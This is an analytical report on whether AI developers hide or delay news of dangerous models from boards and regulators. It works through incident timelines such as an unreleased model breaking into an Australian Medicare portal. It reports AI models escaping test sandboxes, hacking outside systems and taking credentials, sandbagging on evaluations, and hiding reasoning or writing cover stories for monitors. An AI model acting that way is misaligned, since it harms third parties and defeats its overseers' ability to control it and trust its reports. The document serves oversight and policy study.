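# Why AI developers might hide or delay news of a dangerously capable system from their boards and regulators

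## Unreleased AI systems and who is supposed to be told about them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build AI systems close to the limit of what anyone can currently make. A developer's newest system is usually one the public has never used. Employees train, test and use it for weeks or months before customers get it, and some systems are never released to customers. During that time, the company's directors and government regulators know mostly what the people building the system choose to tell them.

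AI developers can have reasons to tell their boards and regulators less than they know, or to tell them late, because news that a system is dangerous can stop a training run, delay a product or prompt a regulator to intervene. It is harder to establish whether developers do hide or delay such news. Most of the public evidence concerns incidents that companies reported late, which is less serious than hiding what a system can do.

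### From training to release

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers save copies of the model during training, so researchers can test it for abilities such as hacking long before training ends.

What happens next depends on the company. There are three stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of the company's own practice:

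- Research: staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach.
- Internal deployment: employees use the model for practical work.
- External deployment: people and organisations outside the company get access.

A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

The stage that matters most here is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Stix and colleagues show that this stage can last six months or more. They note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, and that it finished a speech system called Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022,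 half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues found little other evidence, and they describe the evidence as limited.

Once a system is released, customers report faults, academics probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders get none of this information about an internal system. The internal version may also differ from the one on sale. Companies often let researchers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to change company code or launch training runs. So even a thorough outside test of the public version can miss risks in the internal one, although both come from the same underlying model.

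Regulators see more of what happens inside other dangerous industries than inside AI companies. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts. An AI regulator can't know what information to demand without already having some information about internal systems.

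Developers volunteer some information. OpenAI recently published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the figures come from the company's own code and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the American outlet TechCrunch.

### Who hears the news, and what they can do with it

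Suppose a researcher runs a hacking test on a half-trained model, and the model breaks into a practice server that no earlier model had breached. At that point, perhaps three people know. The researcher can repeat the test, check for a fluke and ask colleagues to pause the run, but usually cannot commit the company's money or change its release plans.

At OpenAI, the result should then reach the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal safety leaders from several departments. The group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

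Executives are the people who can immediately stop a run, pay for safeguards or block a release, and they have done some of this in 2026. OpenAI reports pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pre-training of new models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any safety incident.

The board sits above the executives. Directors can question a decision and, depending on the company's structure, overrule or replace the people who made it. OpenAI gives this job to a Safety and Security Committee. But under OpenAI's wording, the committee and the advisory group "may" review or oversee the company's determinations, which seems to leave people lower down some say in what gets reported upward.

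Unlike anyone inside the company, a regulator can warn hospitals, banks and software makers about a threat, ask whether other developers have the same problem, and go to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general alleged that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some laws now require developers to report certain events, but these laws vary widely in what they cover.

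People higher up this chain have more power but less first-hand knowledge. The researcher has the logs, the executive has a report on the logs, the director has a briefing on the report, and the regulator may get even less. For example, California's law on frontier AI requires developers to give the state confidential risk summaries, but Kwon and Casper note that developers do not have to hand over the underlying test data.

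### Capability thresholds

Developers have tried to decide in advance how to respond to a frightening test result. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a company's policy, or a law, requires extra safeguards, a report or a halt. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the system escaped control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

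The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Secure the model; add safeguards against misuse before external deployment; add safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment |
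| Critical | With tools and no human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal alone | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

"Misaligned" here means that the model pursues something its developers did not intend.

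The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which it does itself. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to do so, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. By late October it was selling a second such model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which has the protections built for Astra and costs half as much as its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI can therefore sell a model that meets the Critical threshold, but only if it believes its safeguards are good enough.

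Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting the document. The company still judged Terra under the April 2025 version.

The weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it. A director who wants to know whether the halt rule applies has to ask the people whose work it would stop.

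### The case that danger begins before release

Much early safety policy assumed that the moment to check a model was just before the public got it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, attacked this assumption in January 2025. Crash tests work for cars, on its account, because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three ways in which a powerful model can hurt people who have never used it:

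- Someone steals it. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Switching the model off does not remove this risk, because the weights still exist.
- Someone inside the company misuses it.
- The model itself does damage while pursuing a goal that nobody intended, possibly during training.

Testing a model just before release is too late to address the risks it poses before then. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure the weights earlier, and to disclose how they make decisions about scaling up. It also acknowledged that keeping quiet about a model gives some protection against theft, and that responsible disclosure need not be immediate, just as security researchers do not announce a software flaw the moment they find it. A developer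 may therefore have an honest reason for some delay, and a regulator who receives a late report has to work out whether that was the actual reason.

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the testing organisation Apollo Research, made a related case three months later and added an economic argument. They expected companies to keep models in-house for longer. A system that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, and selling it also gives competitors access to it. Safeguards on in-house models would probably be weaker too, because safeguards often make a model less useful and there are no customers to reassure. Stix and colleagues worried most that a model would covertly work against its developers while helping to build its successor, and that a company would quietly gather enough power to threaten democratic government.

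Much of this was guesswork, as they admitted, because in 2025 there was no public evidence about what internal systems had permission to do. The Hugging Face breach, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, supplied some. It was one of several cases in which, as Axios put it, models had escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing. The breach is fairly strong evidence that AI systems can harm outsiders before any release, but it doesn't support the scenarios about theft or political power. It also complicates METR's remedy of earlier testing, which is safe only if the test environment contains the model.

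Developers have since largely conceded the point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The remaining dispute is mostly over who outside the company gets to see the evidence, and when.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Nobody outside an AI company can measure the gap between its internal and public models. The boldest public claim about that gap is in an Axios report published on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything on sale, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely,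 and that some want to keep future models for internal deployment only, while others want to stop training new ones. They also described advanced models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. If they are right, even the developers may have an incomplete picture of their own systems.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Some researchers agree that internal deployment carries considerable risk of its own, according to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, a summary of the same report.

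The report is decent evidence that a gap exists between unreleased and released systems, and that it worries insiders. The number of sources is large for a story of this kind, and some public evidence supports it. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. But the sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed are more likely to call a reporter. A regulator can also infer little about a system's abilities in hacking or biology from its strength in mathematics. The report describes the unreleased systems as "far more powerful" without giving a test score or a length of time, so readers can't determine whether the gap is three months or a year, or which capability thresholds fall inside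 it.

### What a system can do and what it has done

In August, OpenAI announced an incident, the Hugging Face breach, in which a system had done something dangerous. It also announced evidence that a different model, Astra, might have a dangerous capability. OpenAI presented these as separate developments.

Whether a model has a given capability is a judgement. Testers infer it from scores that depend on how hard they pushed the model, and a reasonable colleague can always ask for another round of tests. With Astra, at least two weeks passed between "may meet" and "meets". It is hard to name the day on which a company in that position knew about the capability. An incident, by contrast, has a date and leaves logs. It often also has a victim who can disclose it independently, as Hugging Face could talk about its own servers without OpenAI's permission.

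An incident will often also reveal a capability, because the system must have been able to do what it did. It may even reveal something that the tests missed. The problems OpenAI studies include "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real conditions. But one break-in may only show that one target was poorly defended, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold for finding and exploiting flaws refers to many well-defended systems.

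The absence of visible harm does not show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone design a pathogen but nobody has yet asked it to, there are no victims and there is no evidence outside the company. The only evidence is a test result, which a board or regulator will see only if someone reports it.

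## Concealing, delaying and failing to notice

A warning about an AI system may reach a board or regulator late, or never, because someone hid it, or because the developer was still checking, didn't realise that anyone else needed to know, or didn't know about the problem. These cases look the same to the board or regulator but need different remedies, since a heavy fine for lying does nothing to make a company read its own logs.

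### Three tests

Three questions separate the possibilities:

1. Did the developer know the fact?
2. Did it know that the fact mattered to the recipient?
3. Did it mean to keep the fact from the recipient?

Concealment requires a yes to all three.

| | Knew the fact? | Knew it mattered to the recipient? | Meant to keep it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps, for a time |
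| Partial disclosure | Yes, and passed on only some of it | Perhaps | Perhaps, for the part left out |
| Failure to notice | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Delay is the time between the developer learning something and telling the board or regulator, and you can't tell the motive from its length alone. Suppose a test on 1 March finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the chief executive tells the board on 22 March. If she spent that time having the test repeated because she suspected a fluke, she was slow. If she spent it waiting for a funding round to close, she concealed the result for three weeks, even if she always planned to tell the board afterwards.

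The same goes for partial disclosure. A developer that reports a break-in but deliberately leaves out a second victim, knowing the regulator would care, has concealed that victim. If it had not yet found the second victim, its report was honest but incomplete.

Failure to notice is usually the most innocent of the four. The exception is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to test or investigate so that there is nothing to report. A manager who cancels a biology test because she fears the result can later say truthfully that the company had no evidence of danger. She has concealed nothing by the definition above, since nobody has the information. But the regulator knows as little as if the manager had run the test and hidden the result, and her motive is much the same.

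The three tests work better when applied to a particular person or team and a particular recipient. A security engineer may know about a break-in for weeks before the chief executive does, and the directors may never hear of it, so "did the company know?" is often too vague to answer. At least in principle, an executive can also conceal something from the board that the company has already reported to a regulator.

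### Precedents in tobacco, drugs and chemicals

Other industries have had much longer to practise withholding. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), drew on the history of tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies to sort the ways in which an AI developer could obstruct knowledge of risk. They arrived at four types:

- Information generation: influencing what research happens and how.
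- Information visibility: controlling who gets to see information, inside the company and outside it.
- Perceived information credibility: shaping how people interpret evidence of risk and whether they trust it.
- Information acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk.

The first type includes strategic ignorance, because a company that controls the research can make sure nobody asks awkward questions. The second type includes concealment, deliberate delay and deliberate partial disclosure. The third has no counterpart in the three tests, because a company can attack the credibility of evidence that everyone already has. The fourth affects the second test, because managers who have persuaded themselves that a result is not a risk will see no reason to report it, and they may be sincere.

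The Tobacco Institute, the American tobacco industry's lobby group, worked on credibility by running a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to train employees and allies in cigarette-friendly messaging. *INDRA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for searching industry archives, reports that a search for the college's name returns 2,936 documents, which the industry never meant outsiders to read. The tool also produced a timeline of what *INDRA* describes as efforts by chemical manufacturers to suppress evidence that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease. Such suppression would be a matter of visibility, as was GlaxoSmithKline's failure to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia to the US Food and Drug Administration. The company pleaded guilty to that failure in 2012.

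Ezell and Bucknall's types catalogue what companies can do, and are not evidence that AI developers have done it. Ezell and Bucknall claim only that developers may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort information about risk. The types are useful mainly for choosing a remedy. Of the policy options Ezell and Bucknall list, mandatory experimentation would help against a company that avoids running tests, while whistleblower protection helps only if someone inside the company already knows about the risk.

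The older cases also suggest that the third test is hard to apply. Outsiders can discuss the tobacco companies' intentions with confidence because they can read the companies' internal papers, largely thanks to lawsuits, but they have no similar archive for AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that litigation eventually brought the tobacco information to light, but only after devastating consequences for public health. The resulting settlement required tobacco companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

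### The Medicare portal

One of the best-documented late reports by an AI developer concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. One of the model's tasks, drawn from a broad collection of research questions, was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria.

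OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. Instead, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of a later company statement, reports that the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. It did not access individual patients' records.

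Much of the chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, sets them out in order.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The model enters the portal | 0 |
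| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears | 93 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 98 |

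The 84 days run from an American date to an Australian one. Anyone who keeps to a single clock will get 83.

### Fifty-five days unnoticed

There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion before August. The company had records of what its model had done, but it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs only after the Hugging Face incident in July. By the three tests, these 55 days count as a failure to notice.

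The eight weeks before OpenAI's discovery made up about two-thirds of the total delay. Even if OpenAI had told the Australian government within an hour of the discovery, the government would still have learned that late. A rule requiring developers to report promptly what they know would not have shortened those eight weeks.

OpenAI might have noticed sooner, and at less cost, by monitoring its models during tests than by searching old logs. The search covered billions of runs and by early October was costing the company more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), which puts its scale at about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 dedicated processors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company now monitors training models in real time during tests,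 with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

So the eight weeks were probably avoidable, and they reflect how much monitoring OpenAI had in place in June. Calling this strategic ignorance would require evidence that the company limited its monitoring because it preferred not to know. No public evidence suggests this, and the decision to pay for such a large retrospective search counts somewhat against it.

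### Twenty-nine days known but unreported

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. That count is a minimum, because the security team had written the incident down by 12 August and someone may have spotted it earlier. OpenAI dates the discovery to mid-August, while Guardian Australia's reporting seems to imply the first days of the month.

The first test is clearly met for this period, at least for the security team, and the second is met for some recipients. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the obvious reason to tell a system's owner about a vulnerability is to let them fix it. Services Australia presumably left the vulnerability unfixed throughout those four weeks because it didn't know about it.

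OpenAI at first attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the hearing, Kwon similarly said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected organisations. He added that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they wanted to contact their technical counterparts and did not go to ministers.

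The first explanation is partly convincing. OpenAI was working through a very large number of records, and it has now told more than 100 organisations about broadly similar incidents. Unchecked warnings would have included some false alarms. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability within four days of opening the email, including a weekend. Its job was much easier than OpenAI's because it had a precise lead, but the comparison still makes it hard to believe that validation needed all 29 days. Even if it did, OpenAI could have told the agency in the meantime that it had seen something worrying and was still investigating.

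Kwon more or less accepted this. He told the committee that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and that it had learned to report even with partial information. OpenAI had apologised a week earlier in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The explanation about technical counterparts is plausible and bears on the second test. It suggests that staff understood why the incident mattered to whoever maintained the portal, but not why a government would want to know that a foreign company's AI system had broken into one of its websites. That would be poor judgement rather than an attempt to conceal the incident from the government.

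### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They began validating it on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

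OpenAI is partly responsible for the delay, because a phone call to the right official would have saved at least most of the first two days. The government is responsible for the rest. Like OpenAI, by its own account, government staff wanted to be sure of the facts before passing them up. Information Age reports that the tabled messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready to, so officials, too, can want to control when news comes out.

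Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the manner of notification was unacceptable. He was right about the company, but the last nine of the 93 days his office waited had little to do with OpenAI's willingness to talk.

### What OpenAI's first reports left out

The Medicare case also involves partial disclosure, in two respects.

OpenAI's review had identified activity on four Australian government services by mid-August, but the company did not tell the agencies until September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, it told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the same day the general public found out. Measured from 12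 August, the delays were 29, 37 and 43 days.

The order of the notices roughly follows how serious the incidents were. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. Ranking notices by severity is sensible, but it meant that nobody in the federal government had a full picture when the government spoke to the public. On 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the activity on the other three sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Four days later OpenAI stated that a model had also obtained configuration data and operational logs from the crime statistics bureau. The bureau had known for almost a week by the time Marles spoke, so part of the failure may have been in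 communication between the state and federal governments.

The other gap is more troubling. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI's security team told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The review may well have turned up more in those 18 days. But if the security team knew about the credentials when it wrote the email, it left out something the agency needed to act on immediately, because anyone with stolen credentials may be able to use them until the owner changes them.

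### Who knew inside OpenAI

The security team knew by 12 August. The legal team knew by 10 September at the latest, since it helped to write the email. This comes from Guardian Australia's reporting, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relays in *Culmea ironiei*. The two teams used AI to generate parts of the email, and people checked the final version. Kwon had told the committee that he didn't think staff had used AI for this, but that he would check. The detail is trivial in itself, but it suggests that a senior executive preparing to answer questions about a five-paragraph email may not know how his colleagues wrote it.

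The more important question is when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, found out. He met Marles in person on 1 September, at least 20 days after the security team had documented the breach and nine days before anyone emailed Services Australia. According to the Guardian, they did not discuss the breach.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Altman knew about the breach. Kwon's claim that staff treated it as a technical matter is consistent with Altman not having heard. But OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face, and one would expect a security team to tell senior management about an intrusion into a foreign government's website, particularly before the chief executive meets that government's deputy leader. The committee could not ask Altman on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported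 that he had declined to appear and sent Kwon instead.

Whether Altman knew would change how to classify the case. If he did, someone with the authority to speak for the company sat across from the ideal person to tell and said nothing. That would look much more like concealment, though he might still have been waiting for his staff to finish checking. If he did not know, people at OpenAI had known for almost three weeks without the news reaching their chief executive, and the directors had even less chance of hearing it from him.

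### Google and Anthropic

The same split applies to two other cases, though their dates are much rougher. Both involve Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for hacking ability. Its tests mistakenly gave several developers' models access to the real internet, and some of the models broke into real companies.

Google's Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies in May 2026. Irregular's spokesperson said the firm notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). If that was the first Google heard of it, the incidents went unnoticed for seven to 13 weeks, depending on when in May they happened. Another seven or eight weeks passed before Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story.

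Google may have told some parties privately during those seven or eight weeks. It said that it had made sure the three companies knew and had notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, but it gave no dates for either. Whether a regulator has grounds for complaint depends on when the authorities heard, which could have been July or September.

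Google clearly decided not to tell the public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports its defence that no announcement was needed because its safety checks had worked as intended, with the model stopping by itself in all three cases. This isn't very convincing, because the model had still entered strangers' systems before it stopped, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents from the same set of cybersecurity tests. Still, Google was arguing that the public didn't need the information, which is a dispute over the second test.

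Anthropic was faster, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in evaluations dating back to April, the news agency Anadolu reported. If Anthropic also learned of this from Irregular in late July, the earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three to four months, and the company then held the news for about ten days at most. But Irregular's notice is only the latest point at which Anthropic could have found out, and its own staff may have seen something in the logs earlier.

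In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns. The resignation need not have prompted the disclosure, despite the suspicious timing, because a developer's first search can miss incidents. Outsiders again lack the important date, which is when somebody at Anthropic first recognised the fourth event as an incident.

| Case | First incident | Developer knew by | Affected organisations heard | Public heard |
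|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July, perhaps earlier | Date unknown | 18 September |
| Anthropic, first three organisations | April | Late July, perhaps earlier | Date unknown | 30 July |

### Whether any of this was concealment

None of the three cases meets the definition on the public evidence.

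Google comes closest to concealing something from the public, because it knew about the incidents and chose not to announce them. But it says it told the authorities and the people whose systems its model had entered, and a company can reasonably owe them an account that it doesn't owe the public. This judgement would have to change if it emerged that Google contacted the authorities only after the Wall Street Journal had called.

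Anthropic's case looks mostly like a failure to notice, followed by a short delay.

The Medicare case is the most serious, because the recipient was a government and OpenAI took 29 days after discovering the breach to report it. OpenAI meets the first two tests for that period. The meeting with Marles, the choice of a public inbox and the missing credentials are reasons to suspect that it also meets the third. The best evidence against that is that OpenAI reported the breach at all. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered it otherwise, so a company determined to hide the intrusion could probably have done so by not sending the email. OpenAI could still have decided to hold the news back for a few weeks, perhaps to prepare for the reaction, which would count as concealment while it lasted. But carelessness and a badly chosen channel explain the known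 facts about as well, and they are more common.

OpenAI's internal messages between 12 August and 10 September are the documents that could decide the matter. The papers tabled in Canberra came from the Australian government, so they record what officials received and did, but very little of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking.

All three cases also concern incidents, so they are weak evidence about whether developers hide dangerous capabilities. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", so Australia would have learned little about the full capabilities of OpenAI's unreleased models even from a prompt report.

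## What a developer gains and loses by telling

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have a dangerous capability, about a day after reaching that conclusion. Yet it took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. One possible explanation is that OpenAI stood to gain more, or lose less, from the first disclosure than from the second.

### The comparison

Four quantities are enough to set out the decision:

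- C is the cost of telling, such as a delayed release, extra safeguards or a lost lead over rivals.
- A is the benefit of telling, such as attention, goodwill or legal cover against a later charge of concealment.
- q is the probability that someone finds out if the developer says nothing.
- L is the loss to the developer if someone does.

A developer that cares only about its own interests tells when

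C − A < q × L

The left side is the net cost of telling, and the right side is the expected cost of silence.

In an invented example, C is $400 million, A is $100 million and L is $1 billion, so telling costs the developer $300 million on balance. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence has an expected cost of $200 million, and the developer keeps quiet. At 40%, the expected cost of silence rises to $400 million, and the developer tells. The two options cost the same when the chance is 30%.

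C should include only the costs that telling adds, so it excludes the cost of any safeguards the developer would build anyway. L includes safeguards and delays as well as punishment, because a regulator who discovers the problem will probably demand the same safeguards and delays as one who heard about it from the developer.

Harm to other people affects the comparison only if the developer has to bear some of it. Suppose silence also exposes outsiders to an expected harm of 2,000, and the developer expects to pay 3% of this through lawsuits and lost customers. At a 20% chance of discovery, its expected cost of silence rises from 200 to 260, which is still less than the 300 cost of telling. Society would be far better off if the developer told, but telling becomes the developer's best choice only if it bears more than 5% of the harm. The comparison also leaves out any concern for strangers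 that people who run AI companies may have.

It also leaves out timing. With a 40% chance of eventual discovery, telling at once has a lower expected loss (300) than never telling (400). But if the developer waits a month, it may be able to finish its safeguards first, which could cut C from 400 to 250. If the chance of discovery during that month is only 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 5% of 1,000 plus 95% of 150, or about 193, so the developer does best by waiting a month and then telling. This may partly explain why the public record contains late reports and no proven concealment of a capability, although successful concealment would not appear in that record.

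Finally, the comparison treats the developer as one decision-maker, when a researcher and a chief executive may have quite different amounts at stake.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic suffered the largest known setback from a government learning something worrying about a model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

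Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) identifies the responsible office as the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The government didn't ban American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

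The government cited national security. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models by wording requests to get past the safeguards. The fear arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

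Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has reason to be more cautious than the company selling the product. Still, if the results are right, the government ordered the recall over an ability that attackers could already get from other models.

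The episode shows that C can be very large, since one letter took a company's best product off the market the day the letter arrived. It is weaker evidence that telling leads to such an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the launch went ahead. The order followed a report by researchers from another organization. A developer that stays silent about a weakness can't stop others from finding it once the product is on sale.

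Anthropic responded by offering officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and by promising to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. This suggests that the company came to see early disclosure as less harmful to its interests than withholding information, though its choice was constrained. Bove points out that Anthropic had recently filed papers for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could hinder.

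OpenAI also had a release delayed that summer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), whose publisher discloses a tie to Amazon's board, calls the same arrangement a "government-mandated preview" and puts the wider release in July. If governments come to review every powerful model before release, developers will face the resulting delay whether or not they volunteer anything, so it will no longer be a reason to stay silent.

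Some delays that seem to result from telling come from the developer's own rules. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Its policy required safeguards once the company concluded that the model might be Critical, whether or not it told anyone outside. Telling the public mainly made the policy harder to ignore. C is therefore higher for a developer that would quietly break its own policy than for one that would follow it.

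### Alerting rivals

Telling the public may also help rivals, but they learn much less from an announcement than from a release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, explains that competitors can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its outputs. They can't do either with an announcement alone, but they do learn that somebody has reached a certain level of ability, which may help them decide where to use their computing power.

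Keeping rivals unaware of the system is worth something to a developer, though it is hard to say how much. The developer loses that advantage if it tells the public, but it can tell its directors, or a regulator bound to confidentiality, without alerting any rival unless one of them leaks the news.

### Microsoft's rights and the AGI clause

A contract can also make it expensive to declare what a model can do. The best-known example is the clause that linked Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' changing statements about the clause.

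| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI intends to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft |
| 2023 | According to press reports, AGI counts as achieved only once OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | An independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI; Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032, even after AGI |
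| April 2026 | Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032; OpenAI shares revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

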